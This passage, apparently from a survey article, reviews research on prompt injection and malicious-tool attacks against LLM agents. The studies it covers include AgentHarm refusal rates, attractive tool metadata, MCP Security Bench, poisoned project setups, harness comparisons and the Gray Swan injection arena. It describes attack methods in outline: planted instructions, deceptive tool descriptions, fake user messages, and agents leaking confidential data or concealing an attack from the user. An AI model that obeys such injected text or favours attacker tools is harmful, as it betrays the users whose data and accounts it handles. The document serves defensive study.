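The requests with tools also named the tools, so their wording differed from the chat versions. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated several of these changes by keeping the harmful request fixed and altering the instructions around it. The study tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, and the table gives refusal rates for three of them.

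| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat instructions, no tools | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Instructions for an agent, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools, with an instruction to reply in prose | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools, with an instruction to call them | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Telling a model it was an agent had little effect on refusals. Showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, even though the instructions asked for a reply in prose. Telling it to make the tool call lowered them further, for a total drop of 15.5 to 84.4 points.

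The scoring changes between the second and third rows, which may account for part of the drop. An AI judge assessed the replies given without tools, while a program checked for calls to the relevant tools in the other two conditions. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off reasoning where they could, so the drop may be larger or smaller in a model that reasons before it acts.

### Signals inside the model

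A model represents its input as long lists of numbers, one list per token at each layer. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for directions in which the points for two kinds of request differ.

Nawal and colleagues examined the model's internal state at the last token before it starts to respond. They computed an "operation direction" by subtracting the average state for requests with a neutral operation from the average for requests with a harmful one. They found a second direction by comparing harmful requests that led to a tool call with those that did not. In all seven models the two directions were at least partly opposed, with cosines from −0.44 to −0.95, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The internal pattern associated with a harmful operation is therefore also associated with not calling the tool.

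To test whether this pattern influences the decision, they removed it while the model was running. If *x* is the internal state and *d* is the operation direction, scaled to length 1, the altered state is

*x*′ = *x* − (*d* · *x*)*d*.

If a model uses the pattern to hold back from calling a tool, removing the pattern should make it call the tool more often. The researchers derived the pattern's direction from one set of requests, tested its removal on others, and compared the effect with that of removing a random direction. The call rate for harmful requests rose by 2.0 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.0 in Hermes-3-8B, 8.0 in Granite-3.1-8B and 9.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The other three models showed no clear change.

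The results suggest possible reasons why those three models differ, but do not establish them. Llama-3.2-3B had the most nearly opposite directions of any model, yet removing its operation direction did not raise its call rate, so the pattern may accompany the decision without causing it. The choice of layer may also matter. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing a direction from layer 9, where the operation was easiest to detect, did not raise the call rate. In an exploratory test that reused the same requests, removing a direction from the final layer raised it by 29.3 points. Mistral-7B's low call rate may have a different cause, since it seldom called the tool even for neutral versions of the requests.

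In some models, removing the direction also changed how often they called a tool when the requested operation was neutral. The direction therefore seems to affect tool use in general rather than signal only harmful operations.

The internal signal for written refusal also affects tool calls inconsistently. When Nawal and colleagues strengthened it, the call rate fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but rose by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B, relative to a random change of the same size. Gupta and colleagues found that this signal was weaker with tools than in a chat in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B, mostly because the model then made no call. The calls that models did make were still usually unsafe.

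Rodríguez and colleagues could use the models' internal states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones nearly as well when tools were present as in a chat. But at the same detected level of harm, the models refused less often with tools. Ma and colleagues similarly found that models could identify harmful tasks when asked, yet often carried them out.

Nawal and colleagues trained classifiers to catch harmful calls before they run. A classifier that read only the user's request did about as well as one that read the model's internal state. Classifiers trained without harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones wrongly flagged 91–100% of such harmless requests. When the training data included them, the classifiers caught at least 98% of harmful calls and flagged 5% of harmless ones, but all the requests came from similar templates.

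### Whether training in written refusal carries over

Nawal and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse in text also changes its tool calls, which it would not do if written refusals and tool calls were entirely separate. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples involved a tool, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the later test.

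| Model | Calls for harmful requests, before | After | Calls for harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The training partly carried over to the first three models, which made far fewer calls for harmful requests and still made nearly all the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, but it stopped making some legitimate calls. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen began to repeat tool-call tokens.

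The last three results probably reflect the training settings more than refusal itself, because Nawal and colleagues used the same settings for every model and trained each one only once. The experiment shows that training a model to refuse in text can reduce its harmful calls without making it worse at ordinary tool use. It does not show how reliably a developer could achieve this by tuning the settings, or whether training directly on calls would work better.

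### How names and descriptions sway the choice of tool

These results on the decision to call a tool bear only indirectly on attacks by third parties, because Nawal and colleagues tested models with harmful users and a read-only tool. When a stranger plants instructions in a web page, the user's own request is usually harmless, and the models called the tool for nearly all harmless requests. A model would therefore almost always make the call that brings the attacker's text into its context. The danger lies in the calls that follow, which training against injection is meant to control.

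A malicious tool supplier can influence even the first call, because a model chooses between tools by reading their names, descriptions and input formats. These choices are unreliable even without an attacker. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), GPT-4.1 received two tools with the same function and description, and used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request. The same kind of change to a description sometimes reversed a model's preference and sometimes hardly affected it.

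An attacker can overcome this unpredictability by testing many descriptions. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write and revise the names, descriptions and input formats of malicious tools, and kept those that agents chose most often. The attacker can publish a tool where the agent will find it but cannot see the agent's system prompt or change the user's request. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of malicious tools that the agent called.

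| Model | Attacker knows the agent's field and tools | Attacker lacks this knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The 81–95% range thus applies only to a well-informed attacker. Without that knowledge, the rate depends heavily on the model. Repeated revision of the tool descriptions also accounts for only part of the success, since descriptions written with a simpler prompt and no revision already achieved 72–90% with a well-informed attacker.

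Calling a malicious tool is itself harmful here because the agent sends data to the tool in the call. The agents usually passed on the user's personal details when they called a malicious tool, even though the system prompt marked those details as confidential. Under a well-informed attack, three of the four models still completed the user's task at least 97% of the time, so the user might notice nothing wrong.

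Defences in the prompt gave limited protection. Rewriting the user's request to remove suspicious content changed attack success rates by about five percentage points or less, as expected when the deception is in the tool's description. A rule telling the agent to reject suspicious tools did more against an attacker without inside knowledge, lowering the rate for Gemma from 83.1% to 60.8%. Against a well-informed attacker, the rate stayed at 77% or higher for every model.

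When the tools were connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), well-informed attacks still succeeded 81–88% of the time. The uninformed attack's success rate on Llama fell from 76.6% to 58.6%, but Llama's completion rate for the user's tasks also fell, from 98.8% to 58.6%. The attack may therefore have succeeded less often because the agent did less overall.

### MCP Security Bench

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of attacks by tool suppliers. The benchmark runs real tools through the protocol and checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, for example whether a file has changed. It has 2,000 test cases covering 12 types of attack, most of which use a malicious tool. The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average across ten models, all from 2025 or earlier.

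That figure is an average over very different attacks. Success rates were highest, at 76.5%, for tools that requested information they did not need, such as the name of the language model in use. Leaking that name is much less serious than leaking a password. Instructions hidden in a tool's description succeeded 20.2% of the time, and fake user messages in a tool's output 45.7%.

Zhang and colleagues scored misleading names and promotional descriptions only in combination with other attacks, because getting an agent to pick a tool does no damage until the tool does something. A success therefore requires the agent to choose the malicious tool over a legitimate one and then fall for the other attack. A low success rate could mean failure at either step.

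GPT-5's results show that a model can be very good at ignoring instructions in a tool's output and still be easy to steer towards the wrong tool. When a promoted tool asked for unnecessary information, the attack succeeded in 86.25% of cases, so GPT-5 must have chosen the malicious tool at least that often. When a promoted tool returned a message falsely presented as coming from the user, the attack never succeeded. GPT-5 almost always resisted such messages even when no legitimate tool was available, with an attack success rate of 0.33%.

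Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks under attack, 86.4%, and also had the highest attack success rate, 60.9%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate, 19.7%, but it completed only 34.1% of user tasks, and many of the attacks work only on an agent that can use tools competently. To account for this, the benchmark score multiplies the share of user tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.53. It was an exception to the trend, completing 84.3% of user tasks, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, with an attack success rate of only 37.2%.

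## Experiments that change only the surrounding software

Harnesses differ in their prompts and approval rules, so the same model might resist an attack in one harness but not in another. Researchers test this by repeating an attack on the same model in different harnesses. Their results range from a complete reversal to no visible difference.

### Package installation by coding agents

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked coding agents to set up software projects that an attacker had tampered with. The attacker controlled only files in the project, such as its installation instructions, and used them to steer the agent towards a package with a misleading name, a package from an untrusted server, or a version with a known security flaw. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so Bagmar and Saraf counted an attack as caught only if the agent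 avoided or flagged the package before installing it.

The study covered nine pairings of model and harness. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran in both Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The table shows in how many runs the agent caught each type of attack.

| Attack | Opus, Claude Code | Opus, Copilot | Sonnet, Claude Code | Sonnet, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
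| Untrusted server at a local address | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted server at a public address | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted server set in the package list | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted server set in a configuration file | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Plausible but wrong package names | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
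| Versions with known flaws | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Bagmar and Saraf's headline comparison averages Opus's results on the local server with Sonnet's on the public one. Claude Code scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, for an average of 50%, while Copilot scores 30% and 100%, for an average of 65%. Copilot therefore looks 15 points safer on average, but Claude Code scores 70 points higher with Opus on the local server, and Copilot scores 100 points higher with Sonnet on the public one.

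The two cases differ in both model and attack, so comparing them cannot show whether the model or the attack reversed the result. The reversal is cleaner when only Sonnet's results are compared. In Claude Code, Sonnet always caught the configuration attack and never caught the public server, while in Copilot it did the opposite. Its average detection rate over these two attacks is 50% in both harnesses.

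Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on another. If *r* is the share of attacks caught, the interaction between harness and attack is

[*r*(Claude Code, configuration) − *r*(Copilot, configuration)] − [*r*(Claude Code, public server) − *r*(Copilot, public server)].

Moving from Claude Code to Copilot lowered Sonnet's catch rate on the configuration attack from 100% to 0% and raised it on the public server from 0% to 100%. The difference between these two effects is (100 − 0) − (0 − 100) = 200 points, the largest possible value, so no single number describes the harness's effect on both attacks. The effect also depends on the model. For Opus, the same move lowered the catch rate on the configuration attack by 10 points and made no difference on the public server.

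Ten runs are enough to establish differences this large. With 10 catches in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 72–100%, and with none in 10 it is 0–28%. Opus's rate on the local server in Copilot is less certain, at 1 of 10 in the main test and 9 of 30 in a separate one. These intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same project. Each attack that used an untrusted server had one example, so another project with the same type of attack might give a different result.

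### The approval step and the security prompt

Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's success on the local server to its approval step, which shows each command before running it. Copilot can run commands immediately if the user enables automatic execution when starting it. They credit Copilot's success on the public server to security instructions in its system prompt. According to them, these instructions lead the model to treat an unfamiliar public address as suspicious, while a local address resembles ordinary development practice.

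Bagmar and Saraf did not test Claude Code without the approval step or Copilot without the security prompt, and the two harnesses differ in other ways. The approval step is the weaker of the two explanations, because it gives a person the chance to object, but it is not obvious why it would make the model more careful. When Opus refused, it had first downloaded the package without installing it and read the code. Opus also refused in about a third of the Copilot runs, which had no approval step, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, installed from both servers every time in Claude Code. The pause may help a model that is already inclined to investigate, as Bagmar and Saraf suggest, but it is not sufficient. Copilot's lack of a pause depends on how the user starts it, so part of the difference may come from settings rather than the products.

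Tests in a third harness, Codex, give some support to the explanation based on the security prompt. Without security instructions, three OpenAI models caught an untrusted server in the package list in 9 of 30 runs in the main test and in none of 15 runs in a smaller test. In the smaller test, three increasingly specific prompts about names and sources raised the catch rate to 33%, 87% and 93%, so only the two more specific prompts clearly helped. None of these prompts made the models catch a version with a known flaw. In a separate test, an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's catches from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. A security prompt seems to make a model check what the prompt mentions and little else, which fits Copilot's success against only some of the attacks.

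The surrounding software also affected whether the model warned users after an installation. Opus installed the flawed versions in every run, but warned the user in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. Another test compared package installers. The JavaScript installer prints a list of known flaws when it finishes. Opus passed this warning on in all 20 cases, and GPT-5.5 in only one. The Python and Rust installers print no such list, and neither model warned the user when using them.

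### A check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that intercepts installation commands in Claude Code. It checks the package's name, source and version, and blocks the command if it finds a problem. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried it on.

The attack that the automatic check missed uses an error message to recommend an unrelated package. The check doesn't flag the package because it exists in the official Python registry. Every model caught this attack in every run, apparently because the recommendation came from an unexpected place. However, no model caught the flawed package versions, which the check finds by looking them up in a vulnerability database.

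The 10-out-of-11 result is optimistic because Bagmar and Saraf built the program to stop these attacks. It also covers only some ways of installing a package. False alarms appear to be rare. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, each of which has a name very close to another package's.

### Personal assistants in different harnesses

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.6 in three personal-assistant harnesses. They were OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer with access to files and email; Nanobot, a lighter alternative; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with added restrictions. The attacker planted text in a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. Each case ran three times, and the majority result counted. The table gives attack success rates.

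| Harness | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that the most dangerous channel changed from skill files in OpenClaw to email in Nanobot, but the evidence is thin. They state that every harness faced 120 cases, 40 per channel. However, they report a rate of 33.3%, which no whole number of cases out of 40 gives. The Nanobot and NemoClaw figures fit 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total. If that is the true number, email led skill files in Nanobot by only three cases, 15 to 12.

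The overall gap of 8.6 points between OpenClaw and Nanobot could also be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval, based on 120 and 72 independent cases, runs from about −6 to 23 points. The choice of model made a clearer difference, with attack success rates ranging from 40% to 75% across five models in OpenClaw.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did find an average difference between harnesses in a much larger test, described in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, and ran GPT-5.2 in both OpenClaw and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

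| Measure | Tasks | Agents SDK | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of indirect attacks | 1,998 | 46.7% | 35.6% |
| Success rate of direct attacks | 1,878 | 58.8% | 38.6% |
| Utility without attack | 2,806 | 80.5% | 78.5% |

OpenClaw was more resistant to attack with little loss of utility, and the samples are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test may favour OpenClaw, because Chen and colleagues optimised their attacks against a different agent, built with the Agents SDK and GPT-5.1, and kept those that worked. The difference also varied by type of work. With OpenClaw, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 63.1% to 26.1% in office workflows, barely changed in legal work (from 66.2% to 65.0%), and rose slightly in web browsing, from 24.8% to 27.6%.

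In Chen and colleagues' tests, changing the harness moved GPT-5.2's rates by 11 points for indirect attacks and 20 for direct ones. Within a single harness, OpenClaw, the rates of the three models differed by more, up to 24 points for indirect attacks and 31 for direct ones. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the harness plays the dominant role in the robustness of most of the agents tested.

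They also credit OpenClaw with better safeguards against malicious tools, because such attacks succeeded 21.1% of the time in OpenClaw and 63.4% in Google's Agent Development Kit. But the first rate is for GPT-5.5 and the second is for Gemini 3 Pro. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate in OpenClaw was 63.8%, so the model explains at least as much of the low figure as OpenClaw does.

Agents in the Agents SDK and Google's kit often carried out a harmful call and refused afterwards. Chen and colleagues suspect that the invocation logic in these harnesses encourages the model to issue several calls at once, which leaves it no chance to consider the result of each. OpenClaw and Claude Code run calls one at a time. This explanation is plausible and might account for some of the contradictions between words and actions that Cartagena and Teixeira found. Testing it would require a single harness that could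 run the same calls either together or one at a time.

### Malicious tool updates

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, studied a tool that is harmless when the user installs it and becomes malicious in a later update. They ran one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in seven harnesses and compared two forms of the attack. In one, the updated tool description includes an instruction to make an additional, harmful tool call. In the other, the description stays the same and the tool's code does the harm whenever the agent uses the tool.

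The attacker tried to steal a credential, place an unauthorised order, or replace a file's contents with specified text. Each percentage for a single goal comes from 100 tasks.

| Harness | Description: steal a credential | Description: place an order | Description: replace a file | Code: lowest rate for any goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 97% | 23% | 99% |
| Codex CLI | 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
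| Gemini CLI | 26% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 0% | 20% | 99% |
| Goose | 20% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Pi | 0% | 20% | 38% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both harnesses gave the model the malicious description, but the model made the additional call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. An additional call did not always achieve the attacker's goal. In Claude Code, the model overwrote the file in all 100 tasks but used the specified text in only 23.

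The harness made almost no difference when the harm was in the tool's code. The model had nothing suspicious to read and the attack worked through normal use of the tool, so the harnesses' prompts and handling of instructions could not help. None of the seven harnesses withdrew the tool's existing permissions when its code changed.

The figures in the middle of the table are less reliable than they would be with 100 independent tasks per goal. The researchers ran the tasks in five rounds of 20, and in many cases the attacks in a round either all succeeded or all failed. For example, a mean of 20% with the reported standard deviation of 44.7 points is possible only if every attack succeeded in one round and none did in the other four. Tasks in the same round were therefore far from independent, and Codex's 40% for stealing a credential amounts to success in two rounds out of five. The contrast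 between Claude Code and OpenCode is more reliable, because it held across 15 rounds in each harness.

The cause of that contrast is unknown. Kan and colleagues suggest that the harnesses' own prompts influence whether the model treats the added instructions as part of the tool's normal procedure. But the harnesses also had different permission settings. The test software granted one-time approvals whenever a harness requested them, so the study does not measure how many attacks a careful user would have stopped.

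These results are also a reason not to rank harnesses by overall security. Claude Code was the most exposed of the seven harnesses when running GLM-5.3-Flash with a malicious tool description, but it was the safer of two harnesses for Opus when the threat was an untrusted package server.

### Planning before acting

Harnesses can also differ in when the model chooses its tool calls. A step-by-step agent picks each call after seeing the previous result, a pattern known as ReAct. A plan-first agent writes a complete plan before calling any tool, then uses it as a guide.

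Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. They used GrantBox, a benchmark that connects agents to 122 real tools for work such as managing cloud servers, databases and email. Each model faced 500 injection attacks in each mode. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Step by step | Plan first | Change in points |
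|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% | −20.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% | +2.0 |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% | −11.5 |

Planning helped three of the four models. There is no sign that it helped the fourth, DeepSeek, whose small increase is within the range of chance. DeepSeek was therefore the most resistant model when working step by step and the least resistant when planning first. A developer who chose a model from tests in one mode could make the wrong choice for the other.

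Attack success rates of 71–88% imply that the harness did not hold the agent strictly to its plan, since a plan written before the agent reads any outside content should be free of the attacker's instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having a plan helps a model notice injected instructions and keep to the original task. They also propose that more capable models follow plans better, which would explain the larger gains for GPT-5 and Gemini.

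The comparison has two weaknesses. The 500 attacks came from random pairings of 100 user requests with 50 malicious instructions, so the two modes may not have faced identical cases. More importantly, the study does not report utility. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that planning can make an agent less flexible, and an agent that gets stuck more often will also complete fewer attacks.

Adding planning and other features to the harness made no visible difference to attack success on phones. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in ordinary Android app content, such as emails and social media posts. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on the same 142 tasks in a simple harness and in a more elaborate one with planning, memory, error recovery and a component that reviews the agent's actions. Excluding runs in which the agent never reached the planted content, attacks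 succeeded in 64 of 124 runs (51.6%) with the simple harness and 67 of 128 (52.3%) with the elaborate one.

The harness may still have an effect despite this near-tie. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±12 points, wide enough to include an effect as large as the average gain in GrantBox. The result also depends on counting partial successes. If only fully completed attacks count, the rate was 47.6% in the simple harness and 44.5% in the elaborate one. The agent both resisted the attack and finished the user's task in 43.0% of usable runs with the elaborate harness, compared with 46.8% with the simple one.

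The kind of planning may also matter, though neither study tests this. An agent that revises its plan as it works can incorporate an attacker's text, while a plan fixed in advance excludes it. The elaborate phone harness added no new limits on what the agent could do. Chen and colleagues note that harnesses that require approval or strictly limit tool permissions might give different results.

### Crossing tools, models and harnesses

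Measuring how tools, models and harnesses combine would require testing every combination of several of each. The closest of these studies cover two of the three factors at a time.

Kan and colleagues ran four model settings in all seven harnesses, with one tool and the credential theft as the goal. Attacks through the tool's code succeeded 80–100% of the time in every one of the 28 combinations. Attacks through its description succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the combination of model and harness.

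A separate experiment tested GLM-5.3-Flash with each of three tools in each of four harnesses, always with the harm in the tool's code. The tools cleaned up text, calculated statistics from a table and created calendar files. In Codex, the attack that replaced a file succeeded in every task with the text and calendar tools, but in only 68% of tasks with the statistics tool. The model sometimes sent the statistics tool badly formatted data, so the tool failed before it could do its job or cause harm. The completion rate for the user's task with that tool was also 68%, and the lower attack rate was due to these failures rather than resistance by the model.

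These tools differed in function but not in how much they could read, change or send, so the experiment cannot show whether the choice of harness matters more when a tool is more powerful. The package study has a similar gap because it varied the model, harness and attack but gave every agent the same basic ability to run commands.

AgentCanary, the benchmark in which Li and colleagues classify attacks by entry and impact, has more of the necessary parts. It has 496 tasks with working tools, and its evaluation covers twelve models and three harnesses. It separately scores whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether the agent completed the user's task. Li and colleagues found that agents often avoided harm without recognising the attack, so a safe outcome may depend on circumstances that another harness would change. But the tasks differ in tools, attacks and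 goals all at once, so comparing one task with another would not isolate the effect of a tool's privilege.

A full test would also be large, because three levels of privilege, four models and three harnesses make 36 combinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 40% and 50%, researchers would need about 385 independent runs of each combination, or nearly 14,000 in total. Detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points between two models and two harnesses would take about twice as many runs per combination. The runs would have to cover many different attacks and tasks.

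## Attack competitions and benchmarks across many models

Most security rankings of models come from benchmarks and competitions, which test many models against similar attacks. The rankings can change with the attacker's goal, where the attack enters the agent, and how hard the attacker tries.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

InjecAgent, by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, is an early benchmark of indirect prompt injection with 1,054 test cases. Its main result, as reported in Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), is that GPT-4, working step by step, followed the planted instruction 24% of the time. InjecAgent simulates the tools and always places the attack in the first tool result, so it can't measure what happens later in a long task.

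AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released the same year, tests agents on whole tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. Each of its more than 900 test cases pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. The attack text goes into marked slots in realistic content, such as the body of an email. Afterwards a program checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether money has moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses AgentDojo partly because an agent cannot pass this check just by saying that it has acted.

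Developers still use versions of AgentDojo. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's October report on an open model for personal computers, gives results on a variant called Siren AgentDojo. The attack success rate within five attempts was 28.4% for Muse Glimmer, 25.6% for Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. All three models had utility above 90%.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Competitions pay people to find attacks that fixed benchmarks don't already contain. In a month-long contest in spring 2025, participants tried 1.8 million times to make agents built on 22 models misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that hosted the contest.

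Gray Swan's next large contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only attacks planted in outside content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The US government institute CAISI worked on the paper with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, according to NIST.

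In each scenario, an agent was partway through ordinary work when it read text that the participant had written. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. The participant's message had to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model confirmed that the agent's final reply did not reveal the attack.

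The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are percentages of all attempts, including those that participants looked at but never submitted for judging. Of the about 68,000 attempts that participants submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

The concealment condition also lowers the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply. For Opus the share was 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Concealment matters if the user could still undo the damage, but it would not matter much to a thief who already had the money.

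The rates also differed between three kinds of work. They exclude four of the 41 scenarios, which the organisers used in an initial round.

| Setting | Scenarios designed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (shopping, healthcare, finance and similar) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (through screenshots, mouse and keyboard) | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

There were too many attempts for chance variation between them to explain these gaps. The choice of scenarios might explain them, since there were only a few dozen. Three models also skipped computer use because they could not process images. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding had the lowest rate because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. The order also differed for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were most vulnerable in computer use, at 16.2%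 and 1.1% respectively, compared with 8.9% and 0.6% in tool use.

Participants had more information than most real attackers. They saw the whole conversation up to the attack, knew the exact action the agent had to take, and could see which tools it had already used, though not the tools' full definitions. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their protective filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is only partly right, because the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same access could do better.

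Reasoning was off for all of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to keep the comparison fair to models without a reasoning mode. The Arena therefore does not show how well the other ten resist attacks when they reason, as many do in practice, or whether reasoning changes which attacks work. Text that imitates a model's reasoning was the most successful class of attack, succeeding in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% overall. Ye et al. and Illendula et al. found much larger effects for such text, but they matched it more closely to particular models.

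The organisers planned to update the Arena every quarter. Judging by Gray Swan's *Latest News*, they had not published results from a later round by August 2026.

### What a 0.5% rate means for a persistent attacker

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

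The attempts are probably not independent, because 0.5% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted and never in the other 24. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no attack could work in those 24 and that participants spread their attempts evenly across all 37. The success rate in the other 13 would be 0.5% × 37/13, or about 1.4%, and 1,000 attempts there would almost certainly include a success. But an attacker with one goal drawn at random from the 37 would have only a 13/37, or 35%, chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts, compared with 99.3% if every attempt independently had a 0.5% chance.

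The true figure for such an attacker probably lies between the two. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or roughly 320 per scenario, and a scenario that withstood 320 attempts might not withstand 1,000.

Attackers also learn from each attempt, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and faster when someone found an attack that worked widely. One participant's template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

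Another Gray Swan test measured how repeated attempts affect an attacker's success against the same model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than it would have if the attempts were independent, which would give rates of 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

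The 4.7% for a single attempt is more than nine times the Arena's 0.5%, most likely because this benchmark used only attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong, whereas the Arena's rate counts every attempt, including ideas that failed. Both rates depend on who is attacking, so neither is the model's "true" vulnerability.

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 injection attempts failed. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 should have worked. He credits developers' training of their models with making such attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker than the participants might succeed.

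### Capability and model family

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was *r* = −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant. With *p* = 0.3, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if the two measures were unrelated. For 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could strongly improve resistance or modestly reduce it.

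The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Attacks succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on each of the three Claude models, and the GPT models were also among the more resistant.

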